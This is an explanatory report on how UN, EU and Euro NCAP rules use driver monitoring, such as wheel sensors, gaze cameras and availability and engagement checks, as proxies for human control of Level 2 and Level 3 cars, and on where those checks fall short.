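# Driver monitoring requirements as real-time proxies for human control

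## Automated driving, driver monitoring and the question of control

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate the driver's state while the car is moving. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere require one in cars that steer themselves, because good lane-keeping in such a car is no longer evidence that the driver is awake. Ford's BlueCruise, launched in the UK in 2023, is a typical example. On most of the British motorway network, it keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a camera in the instrument cluster tracks the driver's gaze and head position to check whether the driver is still watching the road.

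A driver monitoring camera measures the position of the driver's head and eyes. Regulators want to know whether the driver is in control of the car, or could be within seconds. Nobody can measure that directly, so head and eye position, which is easy to measure, serves as a proxy. It is an open question whether such a check measures control at all or only some of the things that control depends on.

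Philosophers and lawyers say that people have "meaningful human control" over an automated system when the system responds to their reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for what it does. One influential account sets two conditions for this. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and tracing requires some person to understand the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for its behaviour. Neither condition is defined in terms of a driver's hands or eyes.

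### The driver's job at Level 2 and Level 3

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International, which defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation and UN regulators class as a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible for driving. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. The April 2021 edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), separates these two levels by whether the feature performs the complete "dynamic driving task", which includes watching the road and deciding what to do next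 as well as steering and braking. Only features at Levels 3 to 5 do so.

SAE also publishes a one-page chart for general readers. Under its Level 2 entry, reproduced in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people in the driver's seat are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and they "must constantly supervise these support features". The Level 3 entry in the chart from SAE International (2021) reads, "When the feature requests, you must drive".

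The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, makes the same distinction in its own terms. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which are Level 2. A DCAS can handle common road situations but is not designed for all of them, so the driver must handle the rest and remains responsible throughout. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the automated lane keeping system (ALKS), a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. Once the driver has switched it on, an ALKS is "in primary control of the vehicle" and must handle every situation, including its own failures, although the driver can override it at any time.

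A driver who looks down at a phone for five seconds at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres without watching the road. In a Level 2 car this reduces safety, because the driver is supposed to watch for situations the system cannot handle. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself and does not rely on the driver to do so. The driver's duty begins when the car issues a transition demand, a request to take back the driving task. Deans and colleagues give ten seconds as an example of the time allowed. Until the demand comes, the driver can watch a film or deal with email, as far as local law permits. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which at the end of 2021 became the first system approved under Regulation 157, offered online shopping and email on the car's display.

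A handheld phone is slightly harder to deal with than a film playing on the dashboard. UN Regulation 157 requires the car's own displays to cut out as soon as the car issues a transition demand, but no such mechanism exists for a phone. The regulation leaves it to national traffic law to decide whether drivers may hold a phone at all.

Driver monitoring has a different purpose at each level of automation. At Level 2 it checks that the driver is watching the road now, while at Level 3 it checks that the driver is in the seat, awake and responsive, and so could resume driving. Deans and colleagues note that manufacturers typically use similar cameras for both. A driver absorbed in a screen should therefore trigger a warning at Level 2, but the same behaviour is normal at Level 3.

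The levels of automation are easier to tell apart in their definitions than on the road. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that as an assistance system gets better, drivers are likely to trust it more and supervise it less, and may even mistake it for full automation. Norway made a related objection during talks in 2026 on amending the regulation, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making. Its representative welcomed the stronger provisions on driver monitoring, but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring DCAS too close to automated driving, leaving the driver with less and less to do but still fully responsible.

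### What the sensors pick up

Carmakers were monitoring drivers well before cars steered themselves. In 2007 Volvo introduced a system that used a forward-facing camera to detect when the car wandered in its lane. In 2009 Mercedes-Benz followed with one that used the driver's steering movements and more than 70 other parameters to detect signs of fatigue. Both methods infer the driver's state from the driver's own steering. With Level 2 assistance switched on, the car does most of the steering, so the sensors had to point at the driver instead. For the same reason, a 2024 technology review by Prendez and colleagues for the US road safety agency, which Deans and colleagues summarise, rejected steering input as a sign of drowsiness.

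The oldest of these methods measures steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a report for the British Department for Transport, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) explain that a hand on the wheel slightly resists the motor that turns it. If the sensor detects no resistance for a while, the system registers the hands as off the wheel. It has to wait because a relaxed hand on a straight road also produces very little force, which is one reason the first warning tends to come late.

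Torque sensing is easy to fool because it detects force on the wheel, which need not come from a hand. Drivers have fooled it by pressing a thigh against the bottom of the wheel or by fixing a ball or a weight to it. With most of the systems that Carsten and colleagues reviewed, drivers could dismiss the warnings without such tricks, just by nudging the wheel occasionally.

Capacitive sensing detects a hand more directly than torque sensing does. Electrodes in the rim of the wheel register a change in an electric field when skin comes near, so the driver need not push or pull. One supplier, IEE, says its sensing mat responds in under half a second and can tell a full grasp from a palm or a fingertip. These are the manufacturer's own claims, but the speed advantage over torque sensing follows from the method itself, and Carsten and colleagues recommend touch sensing wherever a car has to check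 for hands. Neither kind of wheel sensor detects where the driver is looking, and a driver can hold the wheel while reading.

For that, manufacturers use a camera facing the driver, usually behind the steering wheel or near the windscreen pillar. It works in infrared, so it functions at night without dazzling anyone. From the image, software estimates three things:

- head pose, meaning which way the face is turned and tilted
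- gaze direction, which the software can match to a map of the cabin to separate a look at the mirror from a look at the centre console
- eyelid opening, from which it works out how often the driver blinks and how long the eyes stay shut.

When the camera loses track of the driver's eyes, the software may fall back on head pose, which is a much coarser signal. A driver can face straight ahead while looking at something in their lap.

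Somebody has to choose the point at which any of these measurements triggers a warning. The RVS-350, a retrofit fatigue monitor, sounds an alarm once the eyes have been shut for more than two seconds, but waits between four and seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving about just before. For distraction, the software counts long glances away from the road and also runs of short ones, which are typical of phone use. A contact at the supplier Smart Eye told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a two-second limit annoying. The researchers concluded that three seconds would be preferable, while carmakers in talks with the European Commission were pressing for longer. The remark about truck drivers is hearsay, with no study behind it, but it gives a fair idea of how such limits are set. The camera measures an angle and a duration, and people then negotiate which duration counts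 as distraction.

The camera also has physical limits. Strong sunlight can flood it, the steering wheel can block its view, and sunglasses can hide the eyes. Drive Pilot's camera must find the driver's head and both eyes before the car will take over, and its manual lists very dark or polarising lenses, and glasses that block infrared, among the things that prevent the system from working. Some drivers buy "privacy" glasses to defeat eye tracking. Other failures are not the driver's choice. Deans and colleagues list skin colour, the natural opening of the eye and facial hair among the factors that cameras may struggle with, and the makers of the RVS-350 state that it does not work for people with one eye or white eyebrows. People in the industry told the same researchers that performance had improved greatly in the previous two to three years, largely because of more training data. This claim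 rests on eight interviews, some with companies that supply the technology, and the review found no independent performance data for the add-on systems it examined.

A better camera would fix many of these problems, but it would not show what the driver is thinking about. UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that a monitoring system looks for physical signs of disengagement and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

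### Who makes the rules, and with what force

Most of the binding rules come from UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Its regulations work through type approval. A manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and its documentation to a national authority, which approves the design if it passes, and every car of that type then carries an approval mark. The other countries in a 1958 agreement accept that approval. *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, an AFP report published by CTV News, gives the number of parties to the agreement as 62. The United States, Canada and China are not among them. They belong to a parallel 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, so approval from a European authority is not enough to sell a car in those countries.

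A new regulation takes effect for every party to the 1958 agreement that does not object. The UN treaty record lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the European Union, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom. Both Regulation 157 and Regulation 171 are rules for manufacturers. UNECE states that Regulation 171 is not meant to place requirements on drivers, and that it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand the information they receive about the system.

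The European Union takes part in the UN system but also has its own vehicle safety rules, which go further by covering cars that cannot steer themselves. Since July 2024, new models have needed a system that warns distracted drivers. Norman (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* that this requirement was extended to all new cars, trucks and buses on 7 July 2026. The EU's text then became the basis for UN Regulation No. 183, which the World Forum adopted by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

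Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that tests new cars and awards them stars. It has no legal power, so a manufacturer may sell a car that scores badly. In practice the stars do influence manufacturers, and Deans and colleagues found that carmakers and their suppliers base their approach to monitoring on both the EU regulations and Euro NCAP. Under the scheme that Euro NCAP (2025) announced for 2026, a car needs continuous eye and head tracking to reach the highest ratings.

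The main dates are these:

- 2017: revision 3 of UN Regulation 79, on steering, which includes the requirement to detect hands on the wheel.
- 22 January 2021: Regulation 157 enters into force, for speeds up to 60 km/h.
- 4 January 2023: an amendment raises the limit in Regulation 157 to 130 km/h.
- 22 September 2024: Regulation 171 enters into force.
- January 2026: Euro NCAP's new rating scheme begins.
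- March 2026: the World Forum adopts Regulations 182, on drowsiness warnings, and 183, on distraction warnings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gives 20 October 2026 as the expected start for new regulations from that session.
- 24 June 2026: the World Forum adopts the first global rules for fully automated driving, a date that comes from Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

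Accounts differ on when the June rules take effect. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they do so in about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party that prepared the text, told AFP to expect January 2027. The new rules do not cover assistance systems, so a driver whose car steers under Regulation 171 still has to watch the road.

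## Availability: what Regulation 157 asks of a driver who may look away

In a car approved under Regulation 157, the driver may stop watching the road once the automated lane keeping system (ALKS) is on. The driver may still have to take over in response to a transition demand, so the car keeps checking that the driver is in position and responsive enough to do so. The regulation's term for this is availability. Paragraph 6.1 sets out the checks, starting with whether the driver is in the seat.

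### Seat, belt and signs of life

The car must issue a transition demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt. It may then use the second stage of the ordinary seat-belt reminder instead of the demand's own sound.

A driver can be buckled in but asleep, so UNECE requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable "unless at least two availability criteria" have each indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples of criteria are use of a control that only the driver can operate, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body, but a manufacturer may choose others. The manufacturer may also shorten the 30-second window, but not lengthen it.

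A driver watching a film on the dashboard screen still blinks and occasionally shifts in her seat. Those movements can satisfy two criteria, so the car treats her as available, although she does not know what the traffic around her is doing. If she falls asleep, she stops blinking and her eyes stay shut. Her head may still roll about, which is presumably why the regulation requires "conscious" movement. A camera cannot detect consciousness, so the manufacturer has to find a pattern of movement that sleeping people do not produce, and the regulation does not specify one.

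Each criterion has to show availability on its own, so a manufacturer cannot combine two doubtful signals to conclude that the driver is available. However, paragraph 6.1 does not require the signals to come from separate sensors. One camera can detect blinking, eye closure and head movement, so a blocked lens may remove all three signals at once. If the car can monitor fewer than two criteria, it must immediately give a warning, as it would if the driver were asleep.

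The warning must be "distinctive" and continue until the driver takes "appropriate actions", which the regulation does not define. If the driver does nothing, the system must issue a transition demand no later than 15 seconds into the warning. A driver who moves a little in response and then falls asleep again could presumably restart the sequence, and paragraph 6.1 does not limit how often this may happen. Manufacturers can be stricter, because the system may classify the driver as unavailable "at any time".

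### Hands and eyes at the handover

Regulation 157 does not require drivers to keep a hand on the wheel or their eyes on the road while the system is driving, though it is commonly misread that way. Blinking is a sign that the driver is awake, wherever they are looking. Likewise, under the text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only automated driving systems "may permit the driver to disengage from the driving task".

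The confusion is understandable, because Regulation 157 does mention a held steering wheel and an "attentive" driver. Both belong to the handover. A driver can switch the system off in several ways:

- by using the off switch, which must resist accidental presses and must ensure that the driver has the steering, for example because the switch is on the wheel
- by steering with more than a set force for more than a set time
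- by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel
- by taking hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand or during a minimum risk manoeuvre, provided that the system confirms that the driver is attentive.

If a driver stamps on the brake with no hands on the wheel, the car brakes harder, but the ALKS stays on, keeps steering and issues a transition demand. Using the indicator also triggers a transition demand.

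Under paragraph 6.3.1.1, a driver counts as attentive when looking primarily at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or making head movements directed primarily towards the driving task. The paragraph sets no minimum duration for any of these. The manufacturer specifies how the car will confirm them, or proposes other criteria that are "equally safe".

This test is weak because it does not cover readiness, the ability to take over in time and drive safely in the situation at hand. A driver could look up from a phone, glance in the mirror, grip the wheel and pass. The glance shows where her eyes went but not whether she noticed the lorry closing in behind her, and the third sign does not involve the eyes.

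Attentiveness is also a strict condition for only one way of taking over, simply taking hold of the wheel. When the driver steers against the system, attentiveness affects how much force or time is needed. The rules for the off switch do not mention attentiveness. The drafting on the off switch is odd, since paragraph 5.4.4.1 accepts it as an answer to a transition demand, whereas paragraph 6.2.5.2, read alone, seems to exclude it while a demand is in progress.

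One argument for keeping the test easy is that a car that required proof of good awareness before handing over control would sometimes refuse a driver who had seen a danger its sensors had missed. The regulation does allow refusal in one narrow case, when the system detects that the driver's input is itself about to cause a collision. The system may then reduce or suppress that input. The car must log this, as it logs transition demands, which makes the recorded data useful evidence in later disputes over responsibility.

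Once the driver has taken over, the car may not switch on its own to a Level 2 mode that continues to steer. It may only provide some corrective steering, which it gradually reduces as the driver gets used to steering again. Without this rule, a driver might take the wheel but expect the car to keep doing part of the driving, or let go of the wheel in the belief that the car was fully in control.

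### Fifty-five seconds

Suppose a driver falls asleep and gives no sign of availability after second 0. A manufacturer that uses every allowance in the regulation could build a car that behaves as follows.

| Time since the last sign | What the car does | Distance at 130 km/h | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Treats the driver as unavailable and starts the warning | 1.1 km | 0.5 km |
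| 45 s | Issues a transition demand | 1.6 km | 0.75 km |
| 49 s | Escalates the demand, including a vibration or other signal the driver can feel | 1.8 km | 0.8 km |
| 55 s | May begin the minimum risk manoeuvre | 2.0 km | 0.9 km |

The distances assume constant speed, although the car may slow down during the transition demand. The regulation requires manufacturers to aim for braking of no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop.

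A manufacturer could wait longer than 55 seconds, because only the first three times in the table are deadlines. The manoeuvre must start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", and the regulation sets no latest time for a driver who fails to respond. A manufacturer could also act sooner, by using a shorter window for the availability criteria or a shorter warning. For a driver who climbs out of the seat, the manoeuvre could begin after about 11 seconds.

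Level 3 systems on the market have operated well below 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz put Drive Pilot on sale in Germany in 2022 with a limit of 60 km/h, and BMW introduced a system with the same limit for the 7 Series in 2024. Mercedes-Benz raised Drive Pilot's limit to 95 km/h in 2025. At that speed, a car travels about 1.45 km in 55 seconds. Mercedes-Benz left the system out of the revised S-Class in early 2026.

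The ALKS drives for the whole two kilometres that the driver is asleep, so the situation is less serious than it sounds. The system must still keep its distance, brake for a stationary vehicle and avoid the collisions that the regulation describes. The driver's sleep matters only if the driver has to take over during that time. Suppose the driver nods off and, 25 seconds later, the system detects roadworks it cannot handle. It must issue a transition demand immediately, without waiting for the availability check. If the driver does not respond, the minimum risk manoeuvre can begin 35 seconds after the driver nodded off and bring the car to a stop, without the availability check playing any part.

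### The stop that needs no driver

Regulation 157 does not rely heavily on the availability check. UNECE requires every ALKS to be able to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops by itself. A car would rarely need to do this if the check were reliable and available drivers always responded.

For events known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, the regulation goes further and requires the transition demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. This applies even when every sensor in the cabin indicates that the driver is present. A mistaken verdict of "available" will therefore usually lead to a stopped car and a disrupted journey rather than a crash, which makes a rough proxy easier to accept.

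During the manoeuvre, the car must stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be a hard shoulder, a refuge area, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. It must switch on its hazard lights, suspending them only while it indicates a lane change. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes, but one approved only for lower speeds may stop in its current lane.

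The ALKS switches off once the car has stopped. The car then needs manual input to move away, and the driver must restart the engine, or its electric equivalent, before using the system again. This is a nuisance, so it may discourage drivers who are awake from ignoring a demand and letting the car stop itself.

A minimum risk manoeuvre can still leave a car stationary in a motorway lane, which is dangerous. The more serious gap is in how the regulation handles severe failures, such as the loss of an essential control unit or the power supply. The car may then begin the manoeuvre immediately, without the ten-second wait. UNECE concedes that after such a failure the ALKS "may no longer be capable of fulfilling the requirements" and says the system should aim to return control safely to the driver. These failures should be very rare, but when one happens the automatic stop may be impaired, so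 the driver's actual state matters more than at any other moment of the trip. A safe handover then depends on the availability check having been right, and even an available driver may not be able to take over safely if they have just looked up from a film.

### Who decides that the check works

The manufacturer chooses the availability criteria and must justify them. It must show "to the satisfaction of the technical service" that the car can detect an available driver. A technical service is an organisation that carries out approval tests for the national authority. The manufacturer must also supply documented evidence for the number of criteria, their combination and the time interval for each. It must do the same for the signs of attentiveness at the handover. The technical service assesses this as part of a wider audit of the system's safety, alongside track and road tests.

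Paragraph 6.1 sets no accuracy standard for the check, such as a minimum share of sleeping drivers the system must catch, a limit on false alarms, or a range of faces and glasses it must handle. The regulation is much more exact about distances on the road. At 60 km/h a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and a system approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead.

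Some of this looseness is reasonable. Engineers can measure a following distance on a test track, but they cannot easily reproduce a sleeping driver in a standard test, and a fixed list of signs would have tied manufacturers to the cameras of 2020. But the looseness leaves much to the judgement of whichever technical service examines the car. One service may accept evidence that another would reject, and because countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, an approval based on the more lenient judgement is valid in every one of them that applies the regulation.

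Manufacturers also helped write the rules. According to the working papers of the UNECE group on automated steering, Germany submitted a consolidated draft of the regulation on 10 January 2019. A version with input from OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, followed a day later. Over the next week, the two bodies submitted tables on when the system should switch on and how drivers should regain manual control, as well as a paper on transition demands initiated by the driver. Germany revised its draft on 21 January. Availability was still under discussion in February 2020, when Canada sent the group comments on a graphic depicting it. The regulation is dated 24 June 2020.

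### Later amendments to Regulation 157

The availability rules above use the wording of the 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023. Four supplements followed between March 2023 and June 2025. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, they covered data recording for abandoned lane changes, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, and rules on restarting and lane changes. None changed the availability or attentiveness criteria.

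A paper from the Council of the European Union also lists Regulation 157 among nearly a hundred regulations up for amendment in June 2026. The paper gives only their numbers, so it does not show whether paragraph 6.1 changed. Many of the proposals for that session had the narrower purpose of adapting older vehicle rules to cars with automated driving systems.

### The fallback user in Regulation 185

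The larger change in June 2026 was a new regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to cars, vans, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

The new regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the text on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Regulation 157 followed the same procedure. The United Nations treaty record dates its notification to 22 July 2020, and it took effect exactly six months later.

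Regulation 185 refers to a "fallback user", the person who must resume driving when the system prompts them to. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). Level 3 cars belong to the first group. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which serves the same purpose as the minimum risk manoeuvre.

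A car may need its fallback user for reasons that have little to do with technical failure. Draft guidance on the new rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would for example let an ADSF-1 car hand over control when a road safety agent gives it instructions.

The car must check the fallback user for something similar to availability, described in plainer words. Regulation 185 has a counterpart, a global technical regulation for countries under the 1998 agreement, and AUTOCRYPT describes the technical requirements of the two as the same. A draft of the global regulation required the car to assess continuously whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, commented on the draft in February. It supported the principle but objected that the draft did not define either term clearly enough.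 It took "awake" to mean not sleeping and "correctly seated" to mean not reclined or too far from the controls.

The Alliance's objection is fair, even though it has an interest here because US manufacturers certify their own cars and want requirements they can measure. Regulation 157 at least requires two signs within 30 seconds. "Awake" is closer to what regulators want to know, but somebody still has to decide which signs prove it and how recent they must be. Under Regulation 185, that decision depends even more on the manufacturer's case and the assessor's judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

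The new regulation's test at the handover is whether the user is "suitably engaged", and negotiators have disagreed most visibly over this. The draft text referred to gaze directed at "a driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal that would have changed "a" to "the" and added guidance dividing the area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, a look at one zone might be enough, so a glance at the speedometer could sometimes count, much as a glance at the mirror does under Regulation 157.

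Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, want a tougher test. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the amendments they submitted for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. The amendments would let the car check for gaze towards several relevant areas instead of one. They would also replace the condition that the user touch the steering wheel with a condition that the user be physically able to operate the controls. In addition, the user would need to have "demonstrated an appropriate response to transition of control".

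The last condition would have the car measure a small sample of the user's driving, because a suitable response to the handover is part of driving. A hand on the wheel and a look at the road are only signs that a person might be able to drive. To collect this sample, the same group proposes that the system give up control gradually as the user takes over. The system could take back some control if the car began to respond unsafely. If the user was still not suitably engaged when time ran out, the system would end the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the system could instead carry on driving.

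This would be harder to fool than a mirror check, and it would give the car some evidence of how the person drives before handing over control. That evidence would not be conclusive, because a few seconds of steady steering on an empty, straight road show little about how the driver will cope with roadworks around the bend. Much would also depend on what counts as an "appropriate" response.

Another of the group's proposals would restore a protection already in Regulation 157. When the handover begins, the car would have to suspend films and other activities on its own systems that it had allowed only because the automated system was driving. Music and navigation could continue. The working group planned to start the next phase of its work on the regulation in The Hague in December 2026.

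## Engagement: hands and eyes in driver assistance rules

A driver using Level 2 assistance is driving the whole time, so there is no handover at which the car could test her. Regulation 171 instead requires a driver control assistance system (DCAS) to check throughout the trip that the driver is engaged, both motorically and visually. Motoric engagement means having hands on the wheel, and visual engagement means looking at an area that matters for driving at that moment.

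Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are both proxies for driver engagement. UNECE defines driver disengagement as the system's finding that the driver is currently unable to safely carry out "perception, planning, or decision-making" and to intervene. A wheel sensor and a camera cannot detect planning, so a test based on them is much narrower than the definition.

The main argument for checking hands is that a driver already holding the wheel can correct the steering faster than one who has to reach for it first. Regulation 171 limits the force she needs to override the system to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

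The case for checking drivers' eyes is that driving is mainly a visual task. The research organisation TRL made this point in the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, a preparatory study for the EU's distraction rules. Drivers who look away drift in their lane, steer abruptly, brake late and miss hazards. TRL distinguishes visual, manual, auditory and cognitive distraction, and checks on hands and eyes address only the first two.

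### Regulation 79 and the hands-only check

Before Regulation 171, assisted steering in Europe came under Regulation 79, which requires the car to check only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. According to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), the car must show a visual warning no later than 15 seconds after the driver lets go. By 30 seconds, the warning must turn red and a sound must start. After a further 30 seconds without hands on the wheel, the system switches itself off, by which time a car travelling at 120 km/h has covered two kilometres.

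Switching the assistance system off is an odd response to a driver who may be unconscious, because the car then stops steering. In a 2019 report, the Dutch Safety Board criticised the rules for doing too little to keep drivers attentive.

Regulation 171 left the older check in place. Its original text excludes systems approved under Regulation 79, unless the manufacturer declares them part of a DCAS. Mütze, the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), expects the new rules to replace the old ones eventually.

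### The warning sequence in Regulation 171

Paragraph 5.5.4.2 of Regulation 171 sets separate series of deadlines for hands and eyes. The first requests apply above 10 km/h. The table gives the deadlines in the original version of the regulation, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road | Distance covered at 130 km/h with eyes off the road |
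|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | 5 s | 180 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 s, or 20 s | 8 s | 290 m |
| Direct control alert | None required | 13 s | 470 m |
| Driver unavailability response | 25 s, or 30 s | 18 s | 650 m |

A manufacturer may act earlier or skip stages. The first eyes-on request must normally combine a visual signal with another signal, such as a sound or vibration, presumably because a driver looking at her phone would miss a symbol behind the wheel. Looking up is not enough to answer the direct control alert, which instructs the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, without assistance.

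If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself safely. On a motorway, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane during this stop, where that is possible and safe.

The 650 metres exclude the braking distance. They are about a third of the two kilometres a car may cover with a sleeping driver under Regulation 157. But a DCAS relies on the driver to watch the road, so for those 18 seconds nobody deals with what the system misses.

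The gaze test refers to where the driver is looking and does not mention closed eyes. A separate paragraph requires the manufacturer to have some way, such as a drowsiness check, of assessing whether a driver who gives no input for a long time is disengaged.

### Looking back for 200 milliseconds

A driver who has looked away counts as visually engaged again once she has looked at a relevant area for a minimum time. That time depends on the situation but must be at least 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about seven metres.

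If looking at the road for 200 milliseconds were always enough, a driver could repeatedly read her phone for 4.9 seconds and look up for 0.2 seconds without ever receiving a warning. Her eyes would be on the road for about 4% of the journey. To prevent this, UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away, such as demanding a longer look at the road or issuing the eyes-on request at once. It does not specify how many glances are too many or over what period, so the protection depends on the manufacturer's design and the authority that approves it.

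The manufacturer also decides which areas are relevant to driving and when, but it cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel. ETSC proposed this exclusion. Mütze explains that touchscreens now show driving information alongside music and apps, so if the screen counted as relevant, a driver could scroll through playlists without triggering a warning.

The exclusion is blunt, because the timer runs while a driver checks her speed, which is part of driving, and even while she reads the car's own warning on the instrument panel. Five seconds is ample for either, so the rule causes little difficulty in practice. A draft amendment from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would limit "dashboard consideration" to three seconds, which suggests that short looks at the dashboard may come to count as driving.

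The manufacturer must have a strategy for blocking the system for the rest of the "start/run cycle" if the driver keeps ignoring the warnings. The block must come at the latest when the car has begun more than one driver unavailability response, so a driver can ignore every warning until the car starts to stop itself, and do so a second time, before the regulation requires it. Switching the car off and on again appears to lift the block, since it applies to the current cycle.

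### Which version allows hands off the wheel

Hands-off driving arrived through amendments. A "series" of amendments is a new version of the regulation, and manufacturers may hold approvals under different ones, so the sequence matters:

- The original version, in force since 22 September 2024, requires hands-on requests. Where the rules for hands-off driving would go, it has only paragraphs marked as reserved.
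- The 01 series allows manufacturers to skip hands-on requests, to let the car start manoeuvres itself, or both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A treaty notice from the United Nations (2025) makes it binding from 26 September 2025.
- The 02 series, which the World Forum adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026), extends manoeuvres started by the car to all types of road. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) describes two modes: hands-off on motorways, and hands-on everywhere else, including in cities.

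The 01 series had already permitted hands-off driving on motorways, though ETSC's article could leave the impression that the 02 series introduced it. The article dates from January 2026, when only UNECE's working party on automated vehicles had backed the draft of the 02 series. Amendments go through the same six-month objection period as new regulations, so the 02 series cannot take effect before late December 2026.

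In May 2026 the working party also backed a supplement to the 01 series that would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads as well as motorways. It sent the supplement to the World Forum for a vote in November. Highway-like roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no level crossings or junctions. Unlike on a motorway, cyclists may be present, and the manufacturer would have to show that the system is safe around them. The car would have to prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least seven seconds before such a road ends, which is about 250 metres at 130 km/h.

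GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China considered the concept incompatible with its own road classification, and that France said the concept was meant only for the 02 series.

### Gaze as the only check

The original version of Regulation 171 allows a driver who is watching the road to keep her hands off the wheel for five extra seconds. The 01 series can allow her to keep them off for an entire motorway drive. The camera must then monitor her engagement without the wheel sensor. If it gets the direction of her gaze wrong, a hands-on request no longer provides a second check.

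ETSC objects that a driver can face the road with her mind elsewhere, which is also true when her hands are on the wheel. Hands-off driving adds the time it takes to reach for the wheel, perhaps with a phone in one hand.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explained its approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised by saying that the system's sensors monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether her hands are "available" to take over the wheel. In ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), Mütze asks how the car can tell that hands are available, whether one free hand is enough, how the system responds to a driver holding a smartphone, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times. These questions are reasonable because "available" hands are harder to detect than hands on a wheel.

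Carmakers have also used gaze as a command. In a letter to the European Commission, ETSC (2024) raised concerns about a lane-change assistant that treats the driver's gaze as confirmation of a lane change. The system has to distinguish a look intended as confirmation from an incidental look in the same direction.

### Hands-off systems approved in Europe

Ford's BlueCruise and the first BMW system reached European roads before the UN had rules for them. BlueCruise holds an approval under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows case-by-case exemptions. ETSC's letter, sent the day before a vote on such exemptions in March 2024, describes the main argument for them, which is that a hands-off system with a gaze camera would be no less safe than a system under Regulation 79 that monitors only the hands.

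This may well be true, but Regulation 79 is a weak standard to compare against. As ETSC pointed out, the more useful comparison is with a system that checks both hands and eyes. A study sponsored by the German car industry concluded that driving hands-off was no riskier than hands-on, but it did not make that comparison. Its road trials also had a safety co-driver in the car, and few people will pick up their phone while a stranger is watching.

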